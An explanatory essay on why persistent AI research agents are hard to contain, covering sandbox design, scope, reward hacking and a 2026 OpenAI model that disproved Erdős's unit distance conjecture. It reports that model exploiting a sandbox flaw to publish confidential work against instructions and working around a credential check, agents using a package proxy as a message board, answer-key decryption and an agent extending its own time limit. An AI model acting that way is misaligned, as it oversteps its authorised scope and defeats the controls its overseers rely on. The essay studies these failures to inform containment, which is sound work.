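# How the abilities that make AI systems good at science make them harder to contain

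## What it means to contain an AI research agent

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop of planning, acting through software tools and reading the results. Containment is the set of technical limits on what such an agent can reach and change, whatever it intends. These limits matter more as agents are given more to do. In its engineering report *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier.

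In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents had acted outside the limits their operators intended. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that got around its restrictions and had also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. To judge whether the two facts are connected, readers need to know what a research agent does and what is supposed to contain it.

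### One research task, step by step

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a program that has an agent improve the recipe for training a small language model. The program is a good example because it is so short, at 630 lines of code according to *Karpathy's autoresearch* (2026), a field report on the tool.

The agent starts with a working training script and a text file of instructions. It changes something in the script, such as the shape of the model or the number of examples the model processes between adjustments. It then trains the model for five minutes and checks the validation bits per byte, which is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions. If this number falls, the model has improved, so the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the old script and tries something else. The explainer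 *karpathy/autoresearch* puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 a night. Karpathy had thought his setup was already fairly well tuned, but the agent found about 20 ways to lower the error.

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how people build agents, describes the same cycle in more general terms. The agent receives an observation (here, the last score), retrieves relevant memory (the current best script), and proposes an action (a new setting). After a check validates the proposal, the system executes it, which changes both the environment and the memory before the next round.

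Most of the hundred experiments fail, and the night's work is useful only because the agent continues after each failure. Long-horizon search is this kind of repeated work towards one goal, continued for hours, days or weeks. Persistence is the agent's tendency to keep trying when it could have stopped or asked a human. Karpathy's design explicitly requires persistence. According to a set of reading notes on the code, also titled *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent's final instructions include never stopping and never turning to a human.

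Tools let the model run experiments by editing files and starting training runs, rather than only suggesting new settings for a person to try. OpenAI explains that the loop inside its coding agent Codex ends when the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user, but stresses that the output also includes whatever the tool calls changed on the machine. A person who reads only the final message may therefore miss most of what happened.

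In this example, memory is the saved script and the history of earlier versions. More generally, persistent memory is information that an agent or group of agents can store and use after the step or run that produced it. Without it, an agent would have to keep starting over and would get little done on a long project.

### The sandbox and the routes left open

Careful developers run an agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a design in which the model itself runs outside the sandbox, and a control program, also outside, passes its commands in one by one. AISI classifies isolation by the tools the model may use, the protection of the host machine, and the network connections to other systems. A sandbox can be strict in one of these respects and lax in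 another, so readers learn little from the bare statement that an agent "ran in a sandbox".

Sandboxes also differ in strength. A container is a partitioned space on a shared operating system. A virtual machine is stronger because it imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, and AISI's toolkit offers it for high-risk evaluations.

Isolating an AI research agent completely would be simple, but for most research it would defeat the purpose. Anthropic says that its most closed product, a temporary container that disappears after each session, keeps possible damage to a minimum but also severely limits what Claude can do there. Operators therefore leave some connections to the outside open.

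The usual reason to give a contained agent some network access is software installation, because research code depends on other people's packages, which are stored in public registries on the internet. Instead of connecting the agent to the internet, an operator can let it communicate only with a proxy, an intermediary server that fetches packages and keeps copies. In its first notice about the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI (2026) described a test environment where the only network access was package installation through a proxy. However, a proxy is itself a complicated program with connections on both sides. The cryptographer Matthew Green recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that the agents escaped through the proxy and also used it as a shared message board.

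Shared storage is another gap in containment, and it is easy to overlook because it doesn't lead outside. Separate runs often read from and write to the same place, since copying large files for every run would be wasteful. Anything that one run can write and another can read can carry messages between them, even if it wasn't built for that. Raftari (2026) compares the year's incidents in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* and concludes that runs that are each properly bounded can together acquire a memory and a degree of coordination that studying a single run would not reveal.

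Finally, the agent needs a way to send out its results. In one training-recipe task at OpenAI, the permitted channel was Slack, a workplace chat service. In other cases it may be a code repository or a folder on someone's laptop.

Each of these routes tends to permit more than the operator had in mind. Anthropic learned this from one of its products, whose sandbox allowed traffic to a short list of addresses. The list had to include Anthropic's own service, because the product cannot work without it, but that service also accepts file uploads from any account. An outside party showed that a user's files could end up in a stranger's Anthropic account even when the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic now treats each entry on such a list as a "capability grant", meaning that allowing an address allows everything that can be done there.

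### Alignment, monitoring and written instructions

People often confuse containment with other safeguards. The most similar is alignment, which concerns what the model aims at. Developers work on alignment mainly through training, and they also steer the model's behaviour with standing instructions. In Anthropic's account, these measures shape only what an agent tends to do, while containment limits what it can do. If a password never enters the sandbox, nobody can extract it from there, whether the attempt comes from a careless user, a misbehaving model or an outside attacker.

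An AI agent's environment needs limits even when the model is well-meaning. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a task description that looked routine but included a request to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. It had no aim of its own and was following its user's request, as Anthropic remarks a human contractor would have done. Only limits on the environment would have helped. A badly aligned agent in a sound sandbox is less worrying, but it can still ruin whatever its operators put in there with it.

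Monitoring means observing what the agent does, during the work or afterwards. It can lead someone to intervene, but by itself it doesn't stop the agent from doing anything. When Claude's coding tool asked users to approve its actions, they approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. Anthropic's automated replacement catches only roughly 83% of overeager actions before they take effect.

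Containment can interfere with monitoring. When Anthropic put one product inside a virtual machine, its business customers found that their security software could no longer monitor what happened there, because the isolation that contained Claude also blocked the software. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that we cannot contain or control what we cannot see. This is right as a warning, because people who cannot see inside cannot tell when the isolation is no longer sound, and an agent that works for days has a long time to find a weakness. Taken literally, though, the claim goes too far, since sound isolation holds whether or not anyone is watching.

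Written instructions can also set the scope of a task, which is the set of actions and systems that the agent's operators have authorised for it. Karpathy's text file prohibits the agent from changing the evaluation, touching the data file or installing packages. It also limits each training run to five minutes. The code enforces this limit too, so a longer run would be cut off even if the agent ignored the instruction. When a rule exists only in writing, compliance depends entirely on the model's disposition to follow it.

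Raftari states that a description of scope in ordinary language does not constrain a process until someone translates it into identities, network routes and permissions that a machine checks. An agent's ability to reach a system also does not show that anyone authorised it to act there. Bhushan (2026) writes in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that an agent's available capability can be "simply broader than its intended authority", even when every technical control is intact.

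The gap between reach and scope is especially awkward in security tests, where the agent's assignment is to break into something. The same steps are authorised against a mock company inside the test but not against a real one, and a network connection has no label showing which of the two it leads to.

### Reward hacking and tests without safeguards

In reinforcement learning, the developer lets a model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make the behaviour behind high scores more likely. An agent's score often comes only at the end of a long trajectory, the whole sequence of reasoning and actions on a task, so the training strengthens whatever steps led to a high score.

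The score is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and an agent can score well without doing what the developer wants. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The recipe agent is supposed to lower its number by finding a better recipe, but it could also change how the program computes the number or train on the text that was meant to stay unseen. Karpathy's ban on touching the evaluation and the data guards against both. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key.

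An agent can hack its reward without leaving the sandbox. The recipe agent might rerun an unchanged script with new random starting values until one run came out lower by luck, and then report an improvement. This is bad science, but it doesn't breach containment. An agent can also act outside its scope without reward hacking, as it would if it found a real improvement and published it where it had no permission to publish. The two problems overlap when an agent has to cross a boundary to take a shortcut to a high score. Raftari's observation that severe harm does not require a hostile goal applies to this case. Persistent pursuit of a narrow score can be enough if the agent can find the shortcut.

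Developers often switch off protections when they test the security of such agents. Released models come with classifiers, separate programs that screen what the model is asked and what it does and block dangerous activity. Developers turn these off because the test would otherwise measure the classifiers, and they want to know the most the model could do so that they can decide what protection it needs before release. Anthropic calls the practice standard for cybersecurity evaluations, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes it as common across frontier AI testing. AISI also gave its agents open internet access, since a capable human attacker would have that too.

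Some developers remove more safeguards than others for these tests. OpenAI ran its test without production classifiers and with models it had made less likely to refuse security tasks. Anthropic removed the classifiers and the usual monitoring against misuse but left the models' safety training in place. In both cases, containment depends more on the sandbox. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the practice is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained. Tests of this kind are also better evidence of ability than of propensity, which is how often a model does something when it can. They don't show how often the released product, with its safeguards in place, would behave the same way.

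### Three ways across a boundary

A boundary crossing is any action outside the scope, even if no technical barrier was in place. News reports tend to call all crossings escapes, which obscures the differences between three kinds. Incidents of each kind occurred in 2026.

An agent may defeat a working barrier. For example, the recipe agent might find a flaw in the package proxy and use it to fetch a larger dataset from the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reserves the term "sandbox escape" for cases like this, where a model exploits a flaw to reach systems it was blocked from.

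The agent can also pass through a barrier that somebody left open by mistake. For example, if an engineer forgets to disconnect the sandbox from the internet, the agent can download the dataset over the ordinary connection without any special skill. It may not know that it has crossed a barrier, especially if it has been told that it has no internet access and that everything it meets is part of an exercise.

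An agent can also disobey an instruction that no barrier enforces. Suppose its operators let it browse the web for documentation but tell it not to post anything, and it posts a question on a public forum. The sandbox has not failed, because the operators never set it up to block posts.

These cases differ in how strongly they support the claim that ability makes containment harder. The clearest evidence is an agent defeating a barrier, because its skill overcame the limits. When an agent uses a gap that was left open, the case mainly shows that someone failed to check for it, though a persistent agent is more likely to find one. When an agent disobeys an instruction, the case mainly concerns alignment and the operators' decision to rely on an instruction.

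The last category is not sharply defined, because operators do not write down everything they would object to. AISI judged afterwards that its agents' actions were outside the scope, but it acknowledges that the agents had no specific instruction against misusing their internet access or deceiving people. They would have had to infer the scope themselves, so "disobedience" is the wrong word for what they did.

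## The argument that scientific ability makes containment harder

An agent that defeats a working barrier uses skills that its developer probably wanted it to have for other work. This observation is the core of a general argument about research agents, which has four premises:

1. Open-ended research needs an agent that keeps searching after the obvious routes fail, uses general tools and carries its findings forward.
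2. To such a search, a containment barrier is one more obstacle, and the same abilities work on it.
3. Training that rewards results does not by itself teach an agent which obstacles are off limits.
4. Older containment assumed agents that give up, runs that share nothing, and actions that a monitor can judge one at a time.

If the argument is right, containment requirements change as agents get better at science, because a sandbox that held last year's agent may not hold a better researcher. This doesn't imply that agents want to escape or that containment is hopeless.

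### From AI boxes to research agents

This worry predates today's AI agents. According to *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), a paper on containing systems whose connections change, containment researchers have assumed since 2012 that a capable AI will escape confinement. The early researchers mostly had in mind hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tied the worry to a more ordinary ability, carrying out long tasks. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (So8res, 2023), Soares claimed that being good at such tasks and having wants are more or less the same fact. Soares used "want" in the purely behavioural sense that a system wants an outcome if it keeps steering back towards it, whatever gets in the way. An earlier comment by Soares gave the example of a biologist, who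 can't write out a full plan in advance because each experimental result changes what to do next, so the plan has to include someone who will think about the results as they come in.

Barnett and Gillen (2024) gave the fullest version of this argument for science in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*. They consider AI systems that could carry out projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Nobody knows the steps such a project requires, so the system's operators can only describe the result they want, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

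The obstacles to reaching a scientific result are also unknown in advance. A developer can't prepare a response to each one, because there are too many and some are of kinds nobody has met. A system needs less computation and works in more situations if it keeps a description of the result and works out a way around each obstacle as it appears. Barnett and Gillen argue by induction that a system that has overcome a hundred obstacles in pursuit of a goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the obstacle occurs naturally or a security engineer put it there.

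They call such behaviour approximately consequentialist, and they define it using mutual information (MI), which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Let *a* be the system's early actions, *s* the later state of the world, and *g* whether the system reached its goal. The goal is consequentialist if, for some small number ε,

MI(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε

In words, someone who already knows how things turned out learns almost nothing more about success by hearing how the system got there. A constraint works the other way round. Let *c* be whether the system kept to a rule, and *s*₀ the early state of the world. Then

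MI(*s*; *c* | *a*, *s*₀) ≤ ε

so that someone who knows what the system did early on learns almost nothing more about its compliance from the final result. "Stay inside the sandbox" is a rule about the route. A goal that concerns only the final state leaves it out, and somebody has to add it separately.

Barnett and Gillen accept that a system can have both goals and constraints. A chess program's goal is checkmate, and its constraints are the legal moves. This works because the legal moves are easy to state and nothing off the board helps the program win, whereas research has no comparable list of permitted actions.

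Barnett and Gillen also doubt that training reliably instils constraints. Suppose a developer trains a system on hard puzzles and penalises it for tampering with the program that checks the answers, hoping it will learn not to tamper. The system would behave the same way during training if it had instead picked up the false belief that tampering doesn't work. A system with that belief would lose its restraint once it found out that tampering does work. A research system is likely to make such discoveries because, they argue, it must direct its own learning. If humans had to decide what it should learn next, it could hardly work faster than they do.

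They were more cautious about escape itself than their title suggests. They expected it to be "incredibly difficult" but did not see why it would be much harder than the research, because both require working out how a complicated system behaves from limited and indirect evidence. They acknowledged, however, that close monitoring makes escape much harder while slowing honest research only a little, through pauses for false alarms.

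In their account, the system escapes to pursue its own goals, with catastrophic results for humans. The four premises don't depend on any of this and apply equally to an agent that bypasses a restriction to finish its assigned work, which is what OpenAI described in its July 2026 statement on long-running models.

OpenAI wrote that the persistence that makes these models useful also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Its earlier models stopped at a restriction and went back to the user, but the new one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, took the statement as a sign that everything was going as people had long predicted. OpenAI's statement supports what Barnett and Gillen wrote about obstacles, but it is not evidence for their claim that such systems will pursue large goals nobody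 intended, because in OpenAI's examples the model was still working on its assigned tasks.

OpenAI's statement covers two distinct effects. The first is exposure, since an agent that runs for longer has more chances to go wrong, even if it is no more inclined to do so at any given moment. If each action independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing a boundary, the chance of at least one crossing would be about 1% in a task of 100 actions and about 63% in a task of 10,000. The second effect is a change in what the agent does when it meets a barrier, which would show up in short tasks too. Exposure also depends on what the agent can reach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that duration alone doesn't measure danger, since a long process may stay tightly constrained while a single brief action has lasting consequences.

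### Doubts about each premise

Research takes long searches. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that a research programme can run for months, longer than any single session with an agent. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that persistence and adaptability underlie success on long tasks, and reports that scores on a simple adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a harder test of software work. But a long search may not need a long-running agent. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) found that several short sessions can achieve more than a single long one on the same budget. Some designs, such as the one in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), leave the information-gathering to audited software around a model that only predicts.

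The claim that a barrier is just another obstacle assumes there is a way past it. *Containment Verification* (2026) argues that if an agent can affect the world only by choosing from a short, fixed list of actions, it cannot express a forbidden one, and a more capable model is no better able to get around the restriction. The paper adds that this guarantee no longer holds if the list includes a general command line, the sort of tool research agents normally use.

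Agents may be better at judging what is off limits than their behaviour suggests. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests workplace agents on actions that are permissible or not depending on records the agent has to look up. When the four strongest configurations had found enough evidence before acting, they made the right decision in 97% to 100% of the cases where the action was unauthorised. Across all 11 models, most of the harm came from agents reading things before checking whether they were allowed to, and only 9.3% came from wrong decisions made after finding the evidence. Consulting the user may also help. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), combinations of model and software that did so more often before finishing tended to overstep less (a correlation of −0.57).

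The description of older containment is accurate for much of what operators built. OpenAI says that many safety controls for AI assistants approve or block one action at a time, and that with long-running models this no longer shows what the whole series of actions is for. Memory is another problem. *CoSec* (2026) examined 795 failures that followed a change in an agent's permissions. In the most common kind (29.9%), the agent continued with earlier memory, jobs or transactions as if nothing had changed. *Emergence World* (2026) argues that nobody can confidently apply the results of short, isolated tests to deployed agents without measuring how behaviour changes over weeks and months. However, the researchers who wrote about AI boxes from 2012 onwards never assumed that an agent would give up, so a critic could say that the theory was fine and operators didn't follow it.

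### Three strengths of the conclusion

People can accept all four premises and still disagree about how closely scientific ability and boundary crossings are connected. The weakest view is that they only occur together. A stronger view is that they share a cause, so whatever improves the research also produces the crossings. The strongest view is that nobody can have the research without the crossings.

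To show that ability and overstepping occur together, researchers must give many models the same tasks under the same rules, and every task must be possible within those rules. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with 13 models and 648 simulated tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. In one example, an agent that only has to draft a follow-up email can also search a manager's mailbox. The models that completed more than 90% of their tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. The Llama models, which completed between 27% and 63%, overstepped in fewer than 18%. The shortcuts were rarely necessary, since at least one run succeeded without overstepping for 86% of the tasks analysed.

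Some of this pattern arises because the least capable models do little and so have few chances to overstep. The model that overstepped least, in 3% of runs, finished only 27% of its tasks. At the top of the range, the five Qwen models had almost the same success rates but overstepped in anywhere from 43% to 61% of runs, so something other than success rate must explain the difference.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that more capable models did not try to cheat more often. Every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks, by going outside the scope or breaking an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for three successive OpenAI models as 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6%. AISI concludes that training techniques substantially shape the behaviour. Its results are compatible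 with those of Cao and colleagues, because AISI compared frontier models with each other, while Cao and colleagues included much weaker ones. Together, the results suggest that boundary crossings become more common as models go from poor to competent, but give little reason to expect a steady rise after that. AISI also warns that cheating could do more damage as models improve, even if its rate stays the same.

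A common cause is harder to establish, because capable models differ from weak ones in many ways at once. A researcher would have to change only one thing about a single model, such as its persistence, tools or memory, and see whether its research performance and boundary crossings rise and fall together. None of the comparisons above does this, and Cao and colleagues say that theirs does not isolate causes.

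*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows what such an experiment could look like, although it didn't vary persistence. The researchers, working at Tencent, ran five models through simulated jobs such as sorting email and releasing software. They independently varied how urgent the task was, whether the agent could still see the limits on its authority, and whether a forbidden action was available. The permitted route was always open. When the limits had dropped out of view and a forbidden action was available, agents exceeded their authority in 55% of runs, and in 62% across ten further kinds of work. When the researchers made the limits visible again, the rate fell to zero, even though the forbidden action was still available.

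Long tasks may also lead to crossings because an agent has to condense its history to fit its working memory, and the summary may keep the goal but lose the prohibitions. In the Tencent experiment, crossings occurred in 87% of runs when the summary left out the limits and in none when it kept them. If this is typical, the usual cause of crossings is the length of the work rather than the agent's skill, and better summaries would prevent many of them. Lost prohibitions can't explain why an agent works around a restriction it knows about.

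Inseparability is the most ambitious claim, and a single agent that did research as well as the best and stayed within its scope would refute it. Supporting it would take either a convincing theoretical argument or a long record of serious attempts to prevent overstepping, all of which damaged the research. Cao and colleagues found no highly capable model that rarely overstepped. They also found that a more elaborate planning framework cut one model's overstepping from 61% to 8% of runs, but among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that succeeded fell from 94% to 23%. That drop could reflect a trade-off between staying within bounds and succeeding, or the framework, which was general-purpose and not a safety measure, may simply have made the agent worse at its job.

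Soares argued on theoretical grounds that imagining success at long tasks without more wanting means imagining "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under the post that this overstates the connection, because a system good at finding actions that lead to X may be just as good at finding actions that lead to Y, in which case people can change what it pursues by changing the request. Another participant suggested having a human rate each hour of an agent's work on a six-month project by how sensible it looks, so that the agent learns to take steps people approve of rather than to reach the outcome by any route. The participants did not settle whether such an agent could compete with one trained on outcomes.

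Barnett and Gillen wrote that a powerful AI that is aligned or safely constrained is possible in principle, but that current training methods are unlikely to produce one. They did not claim that an AI's abilities are inseparable from the difficulty of containing it.

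## Long-horizon search and the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture

In the spring of 2026 an OpenAI model settled a geometry problem that had been open for 80 years. Around the same time, it broke out of its sandbox to publish a result that its operators had told it to report only inside the company. OpenAI links both events to the model's persistence. The link is plausible, but the two cases are evidence for different kinds of persistence, because the model did the mathematics in one long stretch of reasoning and escaped by acting through tools.

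### The unit distance problem

The unit distance problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that nine dots spaced an inch apart in a row give eight pairs at that distance, while a three-by-three grid gives 12. In general, a row of n points gives n − 1 pairs, and a large square grid gives about 2n.

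In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős found a better way to use the grid. Some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so in a large grid with spacing 1 a typical point has 16 others at distance √65, but only four at distance 1. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 therefore roughly quadruples the number of unit distances. By choosing the best such number for each n, Erdős reached

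n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. Since log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent sinks back towards 1 as n increases. Erdős conjectured that every arrangement has this weakness, so that the number of pairs is at most n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, recount that he eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best upper limit they cite, a constant times n^(4/3), dates from 1984 and is far above what Erdős expected.

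On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that, for some fixed δ greater than zero, infinitely many values of n allow at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances, so the exponent does not tend to 1 as n grows. Its proof gave no value for δ. The shortened proof by Alon and colleagues yields about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and Will Sawin of Princeton improved this to about 0.014. A week later, Senger (2026) noted in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that a wide gap remained between the resulting exponent, about 1.014, and the upper bound of 4/3.

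OpenAI stresses that this was a general-purpose model. Nobody had trained it specifically for mathematics or built software to guide it through proof strategies. OpenAI gave it the conjecture as part of a test on a collection of Erdős problems.

### A search without encouragement

Mathematicians can treat points in the plane as complex numbers, so that two points are one unit apart exactly when their difference has absolute value 1. Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole. The model replaced them with number fields, richer number systems that contain many more numbers of absolute value 1. The whole numbers of such a field form a grid in many dimensions. The model took the grid points inside a bounded region and projected them onto the plane, where a great many pairs land exactly one unit apart.

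Sawin explains in the companion paper why people had missed this. Erdős kept his number system fixed and let the region grow. The natural generalisation is to do the same with a richer number system, but any such system yields only Erdős's old bound, so a mathematician who tries it sees no sign that richer systems help. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and let the number systems grow in dimension without limit, which works only if several other choices are also right.

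Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the dimension grow. Tsimerman found the idea "very scary" because it takes a lot of time and often fails. Tsimerman suggests that AI systems may have an edge with such approaches because they can continue for longer without getting overwhelmed. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and a very broad knowledge of techniques. Arul Shankar read an account of the model's reasoning and saw it go quickly through a vast range of ideas, most of them aimed at a counterexample, until it reached the crucial one and worked it out methodically.

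Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. But he was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof of the conjecture, because a program might reach a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard believes that the experts who checked the disproof would have found one themselves if they had spent the same time looking. They had no reason to look, since most people believed Erdős. Wood also points out that readers can't learn from a success like this how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong.

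Patience was therefore only part of the explanation. Bloom writes that a human would have needed serious time on the problem, a willingness to doubt Erdős, faith in other number systems and a good knowledge of the relevant theory. The model had all four. Two of these amount to continuing without encouragement, which supports the premise that an agent does better at open-ended research if it keeps searching after the obvious routes fail.

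According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and Scientific American reports that it produced hundreds of pages of reasoning on the way. It did not need days of experiments. A second system, described in *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), later came close to the same result by organising many agents into rounds of research, here using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Over 15 rounds it carried forward partial results, objections and failed attempts, and it arrived at the central structure of the OpenAI proof. The researchers knew the conjecture had already been disproved when they chose it, so this is weaker evidence of discovery than the original.

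The model also ran with internet access switched off. An agent doing pure mathematics can work in near isolation because it needs no packages, datasets or accounts. The Erdős result is therefore good evidence for the value of persistence, but it gives no reason to think that a persistent researcher must have outside access.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The same OpenAI model also worked on a problem that did involve tools: the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the relevant track, in which everyone trains the same 124-million-parameter model on the same data. Entrants may change the optimizer (the procedure for adjusting the model after each batch of text) and a few related settings. They try to reach a given level of error in as few training steps as possible.

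In an internal evaluation, the OpenAI model found a real improvement called PowerCool, a new curve for lowering the learning rate as training goes on. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. The operators had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which tell entrants to submit their work as a pull request, a public proposal to change the shared code on the website GitHub. The sandbox blocked external access, so the model looked for a flaw in it, found one after about an hour and published the result.

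The model had got past a working barrier as well as disobeyed an instruction. The disobedience is slightly less clear-cut because the model had two conflicting sets of directions. But the operators' "only" should have settled which to follow, and the block on external access supported the same reading.

The escape added nothing to the research, because the model already had PowerCool when it met the barrier. The barrier blocked only some paperwork at the end. An agent that could tell the discovery apart from the paperwork would have lost nothing by stopping there, so the incident does not support the view that research and boundary crossings are inseparable.

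The incident gives more support to the claim that an agent treats a barrier as one more obstacle. OpenAI writes that earlier models were less persistent, failed to find a flaw in the sandbox, and gave up on the pull request. Apparently they too had set out to submit one. If so, they stayed inside because they lacked persistence or skill, not because they respected the instruction. The writer Ed Zitron, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug*, mocked "escaping sandbox" as a dramatic way of saying that the model ignored instructions. That misses the difference between the models, since all of them may have ignored the instruction but only one got out. Still, OpenAI doesn't say how many times it ran the old models or the new one, and it doesn't separate the effect of persistence from that of skill.

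OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other entrants had already seen it. Six successive records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite the model's submission. One of the entrants was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, run as an agent by Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for autonomous research. Opus found the submission, built on it and credited it. Prime Intellect reported on 14 May that Opus held the record at 2,930 steps, so the OpenAI model had apparently published its submission before OpenAI announced the Erdős disproof. Operators can shut down an escaped agent, but they can't recall what it has published. The policy analyst Nathan Calvin was glad that OpenAI had written about the incident, but thought the account's calm tone was out of place given that the model had posted confidential code in public.

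In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and worked around a security check on credentials to do so.

OpenAI's existing tests had caught none of this behaviour. After these incidents, the company paused internal use of the model, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and began monitoring whole trajectories. It then reran a few tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of these, for no good reason, the model explored other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter some belonging to other employees.

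OpenAI then restored limited access. On 20 July it wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. That record is short and covers only the redeployed model. Earlier in July, agents in OpenAI's security tests had broken out of their sandbox.

### How much persistence helps research

Research agents had changed their own limits before. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI built a system called the AI Scientist, which proposed ideas in machine learning, ran the experiments and wrote papers about them. When its experiments hit a time limit, it tried to edit its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. This needed very little skill, since the limit was in code that the agent could change. In February 2026, about three months before the speedrun incident, the International AI Safety Report, an expert review written for governments,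 said that agents could not yet sustain long autonomous work.

Working without stopping may not make an agent better at research. Prime Intellect had two agents compete on the speedrun for two weeks, one using Opus 4.7 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Together they made about 10,000 training runs. The Opus agent kept stopping to ask for direction, although its instructions told it to continue, and these stops left it idle for about 22 hours in its first run. The GPT-5.5 agent was almost never idle, but it sometimes spent hours on the same few settings. Opus finished slightly ahead, with 2,930 steps to GPT-5.5's 2,950.

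The comparison was informal. Staff intervened around 100 times across both agents, and one restart led Opus to a useful new method on GitHub, which Prime Intellect calls an unfair advantage. The result suggests that never stopping is different from searching well, and that people who come back to a stalled agent can contribute something a tireless agent lacks, but it doesn't show that stopping is good for research.

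Longer searches do produce better results, however. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports on 153 later autonomous runs with 18 models. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was down to 3,010 training steps after 24 hours and reached 2,726 in a run of 8.7 days. Gains like this give developers a strong reason to let their agents run for days.

### How repeated attempts add up

The exposure effect described earlier also applies to attempts on a barrier. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with chance p. It then fails with chance 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with chance (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is

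1 − (1 − p)^n

In this formula, n reflects the agent's persistence, and p reflects how its skill compares with the strength of the barrier.

| Chance per attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

A developer who tests the barrier in the top row with agents that stop after ten attempts will see it hold 99 times out of 100, but it will almost certainly fail against an agent that makes 5,000 attempts. To keep the risk below 1% for that agent, the developer would need a barrier with a p of about two in a million. This is one reason tests designed for short tasks can miss what a long-running model does.

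Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can badly overstate or understate the danger. It overstates the danger if some sandboxes have no flaw that the agent could find. Suppose half of all sandboxes have no such flaw, and each attempt to escape from the others has a 0.002 chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 0.001, and at least one of ten attempts still succeeds about 1% of the time. But after 1,000 attempts the chance of an escape is 43% instead of 63%, and it never rises above 50%. The chance of an escape has a similar ceiling when an agent keeps repeating the same few ideas.

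The formula understates the danger if the agent learns. An agent that studies why its attempts failed will be more likely to succeed on its 500th attempt than on its first. Agents that share their findings, as OpenAI's did in July on an improvised message board, can also start where others left off.

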